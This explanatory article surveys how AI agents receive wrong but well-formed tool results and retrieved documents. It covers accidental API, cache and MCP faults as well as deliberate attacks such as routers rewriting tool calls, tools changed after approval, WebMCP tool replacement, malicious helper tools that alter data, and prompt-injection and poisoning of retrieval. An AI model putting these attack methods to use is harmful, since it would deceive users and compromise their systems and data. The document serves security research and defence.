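# Silent misdirection of tool calls and retrieved documents in AI agents

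## What is silent misdirection?

Silent misdirection occurs when an AI agent asks an outside program for a fact and builds on a well-formed reply that answers a different request, comes from a different source, or changed on the way. The reply looks like a success, and no error message appears. The same can happen with documents that an agent fetches from a search index.

### How an agent gets its information

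An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model can only produce text, so to look something up it writes a tool call, a structured request with the name of a tool and the arguments for it. Ordinary code around the model, known as the harness, runs the requested operation and puts the output (the tool result) into the model's input. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the company that develops the Claude models, sets out the loop roughly like this:

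1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls and stops.
3. The harness runs each call and formats the output as a tool result.
4. The application sends a new request, which contains the original messages, the model's reply and the tool results.
5. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools, usually because it has written a final answer.

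The program behind a tool is hidden from the model. According to Anthropic, Claude "only receives the schema you provided and the result you returned". The schema is the formal description of the tool's arguments. The result contains no record of what happened after the call, such as a database query, network hops or a cache lookup, unless someone included it.

Tools come from many suppliers, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents one standard way to find and call them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. A server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the agent application that communicates with it. The client first requests the server's list of tools and then calls one by name. Every request carries an id, which the response repeats. In an example from the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025),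 a client requests the weather in New York with id 2. The response has the same id, a temperature of 72°F, and a field that marks the result as free of error. The July 2026 version removed sessions between client and server. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), which announced the change, each request is now independent and any copy of the server can answer it.

Many agents also reach their model through a router, an intermediary that passes requests and responses between the agent and the companies that run the models. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used one such service, OpenRouter, to reach twelve models with a single key and request format. In step 4 of the loop, the application resends the whole conversation on each round, so a router handles every tool result the agent has collected so far and every tool call the model writes.

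Retrieval works differently from an ordinary tool call, although its output ends up in the same place. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divide it into stages. First, software cuts the source documents into chunks and converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a query arrives, the system converts it in the same way and scores each chunk by its closeness to the query. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, *q* for the query and *d* for the chunk:

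s(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The system then places the *k* chunks with the highest scores, perhaps five or ten, in the model's input. The score measures how similar two texts are, not who wrote the chunk or whether it is right. A plain search of this kind always returns *k* chunks, so if the collection doesn't contain an answer, the agent still gets the *k* most similar chunks.

### Loud and silent failures

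In a loud failure, the server times out, refuses access or rejects a malformed argument, and the harness passes an explicit error to the agent. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a dedicated flag for such errors. The agent may handle the error badly, but it has been told that the answer is missing.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, define a silent failure as a response *r* that has a success status but does not answer the request *q*, and contains nothing to indicate this. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) For web services, the usual success status is the code HTTP 200. It means that the server processed the request without reporting a fault, but the server may not have understood it. In the plainest case, described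 by Li and colleagues, an empty list with status 200 can mean either that no record matched the query or that the server did not recognise a search term, and the response has no field the agent can use to distinguish the two.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a calculator to illustrate the difference between tool errors that are reported and those that are silent. If a model types "15 x 58" where the calculator expects an asterisk, the calculator returns an error and the model can correct its input. If the model types everything correctly but a broken calculator gives 21 instead of 25 for (2 + 3) × 5, the model gets no error message.

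The broken calculator fails silently, but this is not misdirection, because the right tool received the right request and its own wrong answer reached the model. Silent misdirection is a narrower kind of silent failure, in which the model receives a result that belongs to another request or source, or something that replaced the result on the way. Sun and colleagues list three conditions for an accurate tool output: accurate inputs, correct and sufficient context, and a tool that works. All three can hold while the model still reads a wrong number, because they don't cover whether the tool's output reaches the model.

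### One catalogue and three wrong numbers

Suppose a research institute keeps a catalogue of 400 tissue samples, of which 150 are human and 60 are human liver. The counts of 150 and 60 are invented, but the setting follows a benchmark by Dip and colleagues in which agents query a catalogue of 400 synthetic records and get back only a total. An agent has to count the human liver samples, so it sends a request with one filter for species and one for tissue. The correct response is status 200 and the number 60, but the agent receives status 200 and a different number.

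The server may have ignored the liver filter, perhaps because the documentation gives the filter's name slightly wrong, and counted all human samples, so the agent reads 150. (Dip and colleagues saw 10 of 15 public research APIs ignore a misnamed filter in this way.) Or the catalogue may have counted correctly, but a shared cache confused the agent's request with another client's request for mouse samples, so the agent reads 90. Or the catalogue may have sent 60, and an intermediary, such as a malicious router, changed it to 20.

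All of these numbers are possible in a catalogue of 400. The agent cannot count the records itself, since the catalogue returns only the total. The model also cannot rely on memory, because the samples are not in its training data.

It helps to ask three separate questions about any result: who answered, which request they answered, and whether the content is true. The table applies these questions to the three wrong numbers and to another case, in which the catalogue's staff entered five liver samples as kidney.

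| What happened | The agent reads | Who answered? | Which request? | Is the content true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server ignored the liver filter | 150 | The catalogue | All human samples | Yes, for that request |
| Another client's answer arrived | 90 | The catalogue | Another client's, for mouse samples | Yes, for that request |
| Intermediary changed the number | 20 | The intermediary | None | No |
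| Staff mislabelled five samples | 55 | The catalogue | The agent's own | No |

The first three rows are examples of silent misdirection. The last is an ordinary silent failure, which inspecting the route would not reveal.

A good answer to one question is little evidence of a good answer to the others. The 150 in the first row came from the real catalogue and is a correct count of human samples, so proof that the catalogue had sent it would only make the mistake more convincing. The id on an MCP message ties a response to a particular call, but a server can copy the id correctly and still drop one of the filters, and an intermediary can change the number without changing the id.

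A result can also answer the wrong request and still be right by luck. When Dip and colleagues made their catalogue ignore one field, the count stayed the same in about one task in six, because every record that met the other conditions happened to meet the ignored one too. Such a result is not a failure by the definition above, but the same fault may produce a wrong result on the next query.

The same three questions apply to retrieved documents, though the second applies more loosely, because a search index returns text that resembles the request rather than an answer to it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested a pure case of this in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. When their agents searched for evidence on a question, they received paragraphs they had not asked for, taken from other pages in the same question's material. The researchers did not have to invent any false sentences.

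### False data and hidden instructions

The wrong numbers so far are all false data that the agent takes for facts and reasons from. A result can also carry hidden instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that the model will read, hoping the model will treat it as a command. For example, the catalogue's response might give the correct count of 60, followed by an instruction to send the sample list to an outside address. The agent is in danger even though the data is true. The third question doesn't apply to the instruction, because a command is neither true nor false.

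In a review of 135 works on retrieval security, Xu and colleagues distinguish knowledge poisoning, which plants malicious content in a collection, from attacks that use retrieved text to deliver instructions. PoisonedRAG is an example of knowledge poisoning because it inserts passages that change the answers to chosen questions. The two categories overlap in practice. The documents planted in the Phantom and ConfusedPilot attacks carry commands, so Xu and colleagues discuss these attacks under both headings. A tool result can also combine the two, with a false count in one field and an instruction in the next.

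The difference matters most for defence, because software that screens results for injected commands looks for text that reads like an order, and the number 150 contains no such text. Xu and colleagues likewise write that, in retrieval, detecting injected prompts can limit the damage once a document has reached the model but does not by itself stop anyone from planting false documents.

### Why most experiments leave out the route

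Researchers who study how agents respond to wrong results mostly corrupt the result directly, without modelling what caused the error, such as a bug or an attacker. Sun and colleagues wrote the false calculator output straight into the prompt. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, let agents run real searches and real code, then changed only the part of the result that bore on the answer. For code, they multiplied or divided each printed number by a random factor and flipped the sign in half the cases. In the milder version, the factor lay between 1.01 and 2, so a true 60 could become any number from 30 to just under 60 or from just over 60 to 120, with or without a minus sign.

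This shortcut is legitimate because the model receives only text. A 150 from an ignored filter and a 150 from a dishonest router are the same input, so the model has no basis for treating them differently.

The equivalence holds only for a single reading of the same text in the same place. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted wrong code output much more often when it arrived as a tool result than when the user supplied it. If the agent asks again, the route begins to matter, since a server that ignores a filter will probably return 150 every time, whereas a mix-up in a cache may clear. On multi-step questions, Zhang and colleagues found that one small model scored 4.7 out of 100 when the wrong paragraphs kept coming, and 39.1 when only the early evidence was misleading and later searches could return good material. An experimenter who decides how long the corruption lasts has therefore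 assumed something about the route, whether or not the paper describes one. Dip and colleagues made the choice explicit by building the faults into the server, so that the same query always returned the same wrong number.

What direct corruption cannot supply is a frequency. Yang and colleagues report an adoption rate, the share of cases in which an agent repeats the corrupted content in its final answer. They also report an override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the agent gets right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. Both rates start from a result that is already corrupt. The share of all answers that end up wrong in this way depends on a second quantity as well:

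P(wrong answer) = Σ P(route *r* corrupts the result) × P(agent adopts it, given *r*)

where the sum runs over the possible routes, assuming that at most one of them corrupts any given result. For plausible errors in web search, the average adoption rate across 14 models was 68.0%. If one search result in a thousand is corrupt, that rate produces fewer than one wrong answer per thousand searches. If one in ten is corrupt, it produces 68. The experiment fits both worlds equally well.

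The same caution applies to the timing of errors. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tested agents that solve mathematical problems, and the corruption fell on the first tool call in 213 of 221 corrupted trials. This proportion is not an estimate of when real tools fail. Learning how common a route is requires probing real services. Even then, a survey such as the one of 15 research APIs counts the services that can fail in a certain way, while the number of wrong results an agent receives depends on how often it sends requests that trigger the fault.

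## How does a tool's answer go astray by accident?

An agent can receive the answer to another request even when nobody attacks it. Researchers and software companies have documented such accidents in services and tools that agents use.

### Servers that ignore part of a request

Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs, including databases of genes, proteins, chemical compounds and scientific papers. They sent each one an unfiltered query, then the same query with the documented filter, and then with two or three plausible wrong names for the filter. On the gene database of NCBI, a US government centre for biological data, the documented way to restrict a search to humans is to write `human[orgn]` inside the search term. One wrong version instead added a separate parameter, `organism=human`.

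If a misnamed filter gives exactly the same count as no filter, the server has ignored it. Ten of the 15 APIs did this for at least one wrong name, with status 200 and no warning. The other five rejected the wrong names with an error. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, returned 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225, about 691 times the correct figure. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. The size of the error depends on how many records the filter should have removed, so an agent is more likely to notice the ChEMBL error than the iNaturalist one. Repeating the query with a different filter value exposes most ignored filters, because the count doesn't change.

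The researchers tried two other mistakes on 14 of the APIs. When they requested more records per page than the API allows, six APIs returned a shorter page with status 200 and no error. An agent that takes such a page for the complete list will miss records. When they put a typo in the value of a valid filter, such as an invalid year, three APIs dropped the filter. In follow-up probes, such typos made counts from Europe PMC, a database of biomedical papers, 19 to 40 times too large, and counts from iNaturalist only 1.1 to 1.5 times too large.

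Eleven of the 15 APIs had at least one of these faults. The true number could be higher, because a rate limit prevented the researchers from trying the last two mistakes on Semantic Scholar, which had passed the first test.

Commercial services can behave the same way. Li and colleagues sent a people-search service four requests for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The service's term for this role is "vp", and its ranges use a comma.

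| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | not sent | 160,884 |

All four replies had status 200. The unfamiliar job title returned no records, and the hyphen in the range made the server ignore company size. Li and colleagues consider the ignored range more dangerous, since a careful reader may at least question an empty result. Most of the 160,884 records fall outside the requested company size, but nothing in the reply indicates this.

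The two studies classify empty results differently. If a mistyped year returns no records, Dip and colleagues call this correct, because the server used the value it received. Li and colleagues count an empty result for an unrecognised term as a silent failure. Both choices make sense for the studies' own examples, because there may really be no records from the year 20255, but there are certainly vice presidents at mid-sized companies. The two papers' failure rates are therefore not directly comparable.

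### Why servers tolerate mistakes

An API server can reject parameters it doesn't recognize, which is called strict handling, or ignore them, which is called lenient handling. Lenient handling lets a program written for a newer version of an API still get an answer from an older server, and it keeps a stray tag in a web address from breaking the page. A programmer who misspells a filter will often notice that the output is wrong and correct the code once. Lenient handling is riskier with an agent, because it writes new requests for each task, often with nobody watching.

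Even a strict server needs a rule to check requests against, and many API descriptions give such rules only in prose meant for people. Li and colleagues audited 2,501 public API descriptions with 721,320 parameters. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint that software could check, such as a list of allowed values or a numerical limit. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one constraint appeared only in prose.

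They then sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors and excluded those that the servers had interpreted correctly. Of the rest, all 111 requests produced an error when the schema contained the constraint, but 44 of 61 failed silently when the constraint appeared only in prose.

This contrast reveals less about the vendors than it seems to, because 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid, an intermediary that checked each request against the schema before passing it on. The vendors never saw the requests that Monid rejected. The experiment does show that a checker can enforce only what the schema contains, and that vendors often accept the remaining faulty requests without returning an error. The sample consisted of cheap, read-only services available through Monid, and Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid.

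An incomplete tool description can also cause calls to fail. One service's department filter accepted 18 terms, but its description gave only one, "executive", as an example. Twelve models tried to filter for other departments, and all 88 attempts failed. Sensible words such as "engineering" and "finance" returned zero results. After the researchers added the full list to the schema, none of 89 attempts failed.

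A car-listing service caused a different problem by describing its condition filter as "used or new" when it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When the task called for certified cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 attempts and received 21 plausible listings that did not answer the question. Comparing the request with the result would not reveal the mistake, because the server correctly returned what was requested and the request itself was broader than the user's question.

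### When one client's result reaches another

An MCP server may work for many clients at once, and it has to return each result over the right connection. GitHub's *@modelcontextprotocol/sdk has cross-client data leak via shared server/transport instance reuse* (2026) describes a fault in the official MCP software kit for TypeScript that could send one client's results to another. The public register of software vulnerabilities lists the fault as CVE-2026-25536.

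In this kit, an object called a transport receives requests and sends back the replies. It keeps a table that links the number of each request to the connection it came from. The fault occurs when a server uses a single transport for several clients. In the tissue catalogue from the previous section, it would work like this:

1. Two agents connect to the catalogue. The kit's client software numbers messages from 0 upwards, so both agents soon reach number 2.
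2. Agent A, at another institute, requests the count of mouse samples in message 2. The transport links number 2 to A's connection.
3. Before the count is ready, agent B requests the count of human liver samples, also in message 2. The transport overwrites its entry and links number 2 to B's connection.
4. The catalogue finishes the mouse count, which is 90. The transport looks up number 2 and sends the result to B.
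5. B is waiting for a reply with number 2, so it accepts 90 as the count of human liver samples.

The numbers only distinguish messages from the same client, so B can check the number on the reply and still get the wrong result without noticing. The same collision removed A's connection from the table, so A will probably wait until its request times out and see an error.

The advisory also covers a related fault, in which each client has its own transport but all the clients share one server object. That object stores only the transport that connected last, so progress reports, questions to the user and some final results can go to the wrong transport. If that transport has no matching message number, a progress report or question causes an error instead of reaching another client.

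Versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 contain both faults. Version 1.26.0, released in February 2026, raises an error if a program connects a server object that already has a transport, or if it reuses a transport in stateless mode, in which the server keeps no record of clients between requests. These errors alert programmers to a failure that was previously silent, but they still have to create a new server object and transport for each request or session. Servers that already did this were never at risk, and neither were servers with only one client.

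The collision is a data leak for A's institute, because a stranger received its count, and a false result for B's user, because B will report 90 human liver samples. The advisory rates the impact on confidentiality as high and the impact on integrity (whether data stays correct) as low. Those ratings may suit a case where a person opens a page and finds a stranger's project, since the mistake is obvious, but an agent that requested a count and received one has no such clue that the count belongs to someone else.

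The fault can also affect other software that uses the kit as a component. According to GitLab's *mcp-handler has a tool response leak across concurrent client sessions* (2026), versions of the mcp-handler package before 1.1.0 accepted the faulty kit, so login information and tool results could leak between clients.

### Wrong accounts and old answers

A reply can also arrive over the right connection but contain another customer's data. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) documents this in the MCP server for Terraform, a program that companies use to manage cloud infrastructure. The server kept a cache of connections to Terraform, each with a user's credentials, and used session identifiers to tell users apart. But in stateless mode, the underlying MCP library didn't assign unique identifiers, so the server reused one customer's credentials for later requests from other customers, regardless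 of the credentials they had sent.

An agent that asked for a list of its own company's systems could receive an accurate list of another company's. Unlike the message collision, this fault doesn't require two simultaneous requests, so asking again would probably not help. The server might also carry out an agent's changes in the wrong account. IBM gives the fault the maximum severity score of 10. It affects versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 1.1.0, and only where an operator had chosen stateless mode. A day later, HashiCorp (2026), the company that develops Terraform, reported a similar mix-up of credentials in its MCP server for Consul, a networking tool.

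The TypeScript, Terraform and Consul faults all involve stateless mode. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions from the protocol, so any server that still relies on them to separate its customers will need another method.

Caches can cause similar mistakes. A cache stores each answer under a key and returns it when a later request produces the same key, so the key must include everything that could change the answer. A GCVE vulnerability record describes such a mistake in Fiber, a framework for building web services. Fiber's default key left out the part of the address after the question mark, so a request for id=2 received the stored reply for id=1.

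FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, did not include the caller's identity in its cache key. According to Aikido (2026), a security company, versions 3.0.0 to 3.2.4 could give a user with few permissions a result cached for someone with more. For example, if two researchers ask a catalogue how many samples they may access, the second could receive the first one's number even if the correct answers differ. Version 3.3.0 derives part of the key from the user's access token.

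A key can also be correct while the stored answer is out of date. According to Prefect's FastMCP documentation, its cache returns a stored result without running the tool again, for a period the programmer chooses. If the catalogue adds five human liver samples during that period, the agent still reads 60 when the answer is now 65. No software has malfunctioned, but the agent can't tell how old the number is unless the result includes a timestamp. A document index can go out of date in the same way.

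Mix-ups between customers have also occurred in a live commercial service. Asana, which makes project-management software, introduced an MCP server in May 2025. In June, it discovered a bug that could have exposed one organisation's data to MCP users in others (UpGuard, 2025). Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). Jessica Lyons noted in The Register that Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error, so it is unclear whether the bug resembles the ones above. The estimate counts customers whose data the bug may have exposed, whether or not an agent used that data in an answer.

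### How often agents encounter these faults

These sources show that such faults exist, but not how often they give deployed agents a wrong result. A vulnerability record lists the versions at risk rather than the number of mix-ups that happened. In the study of research APIs, Dip and colleagues chose the wrong filter names themselves.

On nine of the research APIs, seven open-weight models answered 92.1% of questions correctly with accurate documentation. This fell to 3.5% when the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation, although the APIs were equally tolerant in both cases.

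Some models are also more likely than others to fill in parameters unnecessarily. Li and colleagues gave models a tool with 20 parameters, including some whose values a model could not know, such as a marker for the next page of results. Two models filled in at least one of these in every call, while five others never did. Each unnecessary parameter is another chance for the server to ignore or misread something.

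The rate of silent empty results also varies between services. When Li and colleagues repeated their experiment with two more vendors, none of the 355 tool calls produced one. One of those vendors required language codes and didn't list them, but every model still wrote "en" for English.

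## How can someone replace a tool's answer on purpose?

To replace a tool's answer on purpose, an attacker needs control of a point on the route between the tool and the agent where the data is readable. The attacker can then choose a number that looks plausible, rather than whatever an accidental fault would produce, and can leave most requests alone so that occasional tests find nothing wrong.

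### The path of a tool call

Suppose the agent that counts human liver samples reaches its model through a router and the tissue catalogue through an MCP server. A single tool call then takes this path:

1. The model writes a call for the count of human liver samples, and the company that runs the model sends it to the router.
2. The router forwards the call to the harness. The router's operator can change the call first, for example to ask for mouse samples.
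3. The harness sends the call to the MCP server.
4. The server queries the catalogue and returns the count, 60. Whoever controls the server can return a different number.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the router.
6. The router forwards the conversation to the model. The router's operator can change the 60 to 20 first.

The router's operator can interfere at two points, and each leaves different traces. If the operator changes the request in step 2, an uncompromised catalogue correctly answers the wrong request, and the harness records both the mouse query and the returned 90. If the operator changes the result in step 6, the harness still has the correct 60 in its records, but the model reads and reports 20.

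An agent may also have tools that prepare arguments before step 3 or check results after step 4. Each of these is another place where someone can change the data.

Encryption does not prevent any of this. The connections normally use TLS (Transport Layer Security), which stops outsiders from reading or changing data in transit. But the developer enters the router's address in place of the model provider's, so the agent encrypts its messages for the router. The router decrypts them and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Its software can therefore read everything that passes through. As Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers*, the router can change the instructions, choose another model or edit the reply. The certificate check in TLS confirms only that the agent has reached the router its developer chose.

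Routers can also forward requests to other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) repeats an example from a study of malicious routers. A developer buys access to a model from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller uses an aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter contacts the company that hosts the model. All of them can read and change the data, but the developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the rest of the chain. An honest router later in the chain cannot tell that an earlier one altered the request.

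An encrypted connection to an MCP server has the same limit, because it ends at the server and so does not protect against the server's operator. But a server's operator sees less than a router's operator, because a server receives only the calls meant for it.

### Routers that rewrite tool calls

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for malicious routers among 28 paid ones bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley describes the procedure. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands can do little damage. They gave the agent tasks that involve running system commands, installing software and changing files. They ran every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file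 changes and processes. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious cases and classified each as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it turned a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control. They also sent login keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, through the routers. These were canary credentials, which nobody has a legitimate reason to use. A router counted as touching one only if somebody later used it.

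| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Touched a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Took funds from a planted Ethereum key | 0 | 1 |

Nine of 428 routers is about 2%. One paid case is too little evidence to say whether paying makes a router safer, but it shows that paying doesn't guarantee safety. The theft from the cryptocurrency key came to less than $50.

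Although there are only two routers in the second row, they matter because a developer who tried either one briefly would have seen no tampering. One changed nothing in the first 50 requests. The other changed calls only when the agent seemed to be running commands without asking for approval, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. The researchers could have missed other routers like these, since they could only send requests and observe the replies.

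The 2% rate applies to a market in cheap, resold access, not to routers in general. According to Crosley, most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers used one of two open-source templates. The study did not cover enterprise or invitation-only services, so a company that uses a large cloud provider's gateway can infer little from the rate.

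Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router to test three defences and four agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the four programs could check whether a tool call matched what the model had written, because no model provider attached a cryptographic proof to its calls. Rewritten commands always reached the programs in a valid format, as did 99.6% of calls with a swapped software package. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the commands from running, so these figures are not rates of successful attacks. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a router can change the code in a software project if nothing stops the commands.

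Honest operators can end up in the same position. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the researchers could see the contents of more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers also set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people's services sent traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and 440 Codex sessions, 401 of which ran tool calls without asking the user. The researchers could have changed commands in all of these sessions, although none of the users had chosen to use the decoys.

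Attackers can also take over a router's software. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the code had access to every request and response on affected systems. Liu and colleagues attribute the break-in to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended one, but Crosley traces it to a stolen publishing token.

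A second audit confirmed no injections of malicious code. Wu and colleagues tested 20 such routers (they call them relays) that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They sent requests for code and setup instructions, screened 3,332 replies for suspicious packages, commands and web addresses, and reviewed the flagged ones by hand. If the replies were independent, the rate of confirmed injections for requests of this kind would be below 0.09%, with 95% confidence.

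The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues sampled a different part of the market, choosing relays with an English interface, card or PayPal payment and a small minimum deposit. Their requests were harmless and standalone, with no secrets to steal and no tools running. A router that tampers only with unsupervised coding sessions would pass such a test. Wu and colleagues warn against pooling their rates with those from studies of working agents.

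The researchers did find other discrepancies. Four relays returned tool calls although the request had forbidden them. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay. The official services returned none, and the problem did not recur when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. The calls named a dummy tool that does nothing. They might have come from changes by the relay, a model that ignored the ban on tool calls, or an error in translating between formats.

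Some relays may also have supplied a different model from the one the customer requested. In the first round, the accuracy of answers from nine of the 20 relays differed measurably from the official service's for at least one model. Seven of these nine were among the ten cheapest, although the gap between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. These relays could have added hidden instructions or altered the token counts. Hidden instructions could change how an agent's model interprets a correct tool result.

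Neither study measured how often routers falsify tool results. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) sorts the attacks that Liu and colleagues define into those that change data on its way back from the model and those that only copy secrets. Changing a 60 to a 20 on its way to the model fits neither group. Even a router that changed a catalogue query from human to mouse would not have met Liu and colleagues' criteria, since the altered call would contain no malicious command or package. They did find that some operators already use their position to rewrite tool calls, and rewriting a number in a result requires no more access.

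### Tools that change after approval

An attacker on the tool side needs control of a server that the agent already uses, either by having run it from the start or by taking it over later. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines post-approval mutation as a change to a tool's description, parameters or behaviour after the user has given permission. Security researchers also call this a rug pull.

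An MCP server can change a tool's description after the user has approved the tool, because the server supplies the tool list each time a client requests it. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reproduces this problem on a server built with a standard MCP software kit. The user approved a harmless tool, and the server returned a different description for it the next time the client requested the list. The protocol did not signal the change or require a new approval. *ChainWatch* (2026) adds that MCP does not require anyone to log tool calls, so there may be no record of them afterwards.

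A client that keeps a copy of a tool's old description can detect when the description changes. But *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, also lists changes that leave the description alone. The operator can replace the code behind the tool, redirect the tool to another machine, or install a compromised software component. The tissue catalogue's tool would then start to return 20 instead of 60, but its name, description and arguments would stay the same, so comparing tool lists would not reveal the change.

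In this attack, the agent calls the tool its user approved, so the attacker also doesn't need to get the model to choose the wrong tool. The false number reaches the model every time, and the attack's success depends on whether the model treats the number as correct.

### Tool lists that change while the agent works

Someone can sometimes change a tool without controlling the server. WebMCP, a new protocol, lets a website offer tools directly to an AI agent, so the agent doesn't have to use buttons and forms. Scripts on the page register these tools and can add or remove them during a visit.

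In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls a third-party script on the page, such as an advertising component. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: saving an article to a knowledge base, emailing a sales report, completing an online purchase and updating a graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the attacker's tool and task data reached the attacker's server. Any call to the tool sent the data automatically, so the success rate in effect measures how often the agent called it.

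| What the attacker did | Attack succeeded | Agent finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a genuine tool during the session | 94% | 18% |
| Registered a false tool first, under the genuine tool's name | 100% | 17% |
| Added a tool whose description made it look like a required step | 59% | 81% |
| Added a tool with a very long, misleading description | 36% | 85% |
| Combined a changed tool list with a misleading description | 61% | 85% |

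Replacement works so well because the agent looks for a tool with a certain name and finds one, which leaves the model little to judge. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, called the replaced tools every time, so newer models have brought almost no improvement. The success of misleading descriptions depends more on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 never called the tool with the very long description, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called it in 72% of runs. When the researchers added a tool with a neutral name and description, none of the three called it.

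The low completion rates for replaced tools offer limited reassurance, because the researchers had not made the false tools return plausible results and the work therefore stopped at the first step. Lee and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew the genuine tool's format could return plausible results, which would let the agent carry on and make the attack harder to notice. They did not test this version, which would be silent misdirection in the full sense.

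Their account of the timing is also hard to follow. They write that a replacement succeeds only if it happens before the agent first calls the tool. But in a separate timing test, replacement always succeeded before the agent started and never succeeded after the agent had received the tool list, even if the agent had not yet called any tool. This suggests that the false tool must be in place before the agent reads the list. Yet in the main experiment, replacement during the session succeeded 94% of the time, and the paper does not fully reconcile the two results.

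The experiments used a substitute for the browser's own WebMCP software and ran the agent outside a normal browser. The rates may differ in browsers with built-in WebMCP support.

### Tools that alter other tools' data

An attacker can replace a tool's answer without controlling the router or the server that holds the data, by getting their own tool into the agent's collection. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) argues that this is realistic because developers often import tools in bundles from public repositories, some of which do not review uploads.

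The attacker describes their tool as a helper for another tool, for example one that puts search terms into the right format or checks financial data for errors. The agent then passes the data through the attacker's tool just before or just after calling the genuine one.

If the attacker's tool runs before the genuine one, it can change the request. In the tissue catalogue, a tool that offers to prepare search filters could replace "human" with "mouse". The real catalogue would then return a correct count of 90 mouse samples. In one of the researchers' tests, an agent trying to find Netflix's share price received Nike's stock symbol from the attacker's tool, and would have looked up Nike's real share price instead.

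An attacker's tool can change the genuine tool's result if it runs afterward. The researchers built a supposed validator for financial data that raised every share price by 10%. The agent had received the correct price from the genuine tool, but it treated the altered price as the validated one.

Models sometimes call helper tools they don't need. GPT-4o-mini could convert company names to stock symbols from memory, but it still used the attacker's conversion tool. Reading the tool's code may not expose the attack, because the part that alters the data can run on the attacker's server.

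Li, Cui and colleagues wrote a program called Chord to measure how many tools are vulnerable to this. For each genuine tool, Chord uses a language model to write a matching malicious tool, gives a test agent both tools and a suitable task, and checks whether the agent calls the malicious tool before or after the genuine one. If it does, Chord tries to steal or alter data. They collected 281 tools for LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common kits for building agents, and tested the 66 that they could set up without a paid account or a complicated environment.

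Chord got its malicious tool into the sequence for 50 of the 66 genuine tools, and altered the input or output of 45. It altered the input of 35 tools and the output of 25, including some tools where it altered both. The 45 tools are 68% of all 66 and 90% of the 50 hijacked ones, though the paper's introduction describes them as 68% of the hijacked tools.

These figures count a tool as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one of five rounds. For half of the 45 tools, alteration succeeded in at least two rounds. The researchers confirmed every reported case by hand and regard the total as a minimum, since a human attacker might succeed where Chord failed. But they assumed that the malicious tool is already in the agent's collection, and did not estimate how often this happens.

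### False error messages

The attacks described so far make a wrong result look like a success. A malicious server can also report a failure that never happened. It might return an error message with instructions to do something else, such as change a file, before the tool will work. An agent that expects error messages to explain how to fix the problem may comply.

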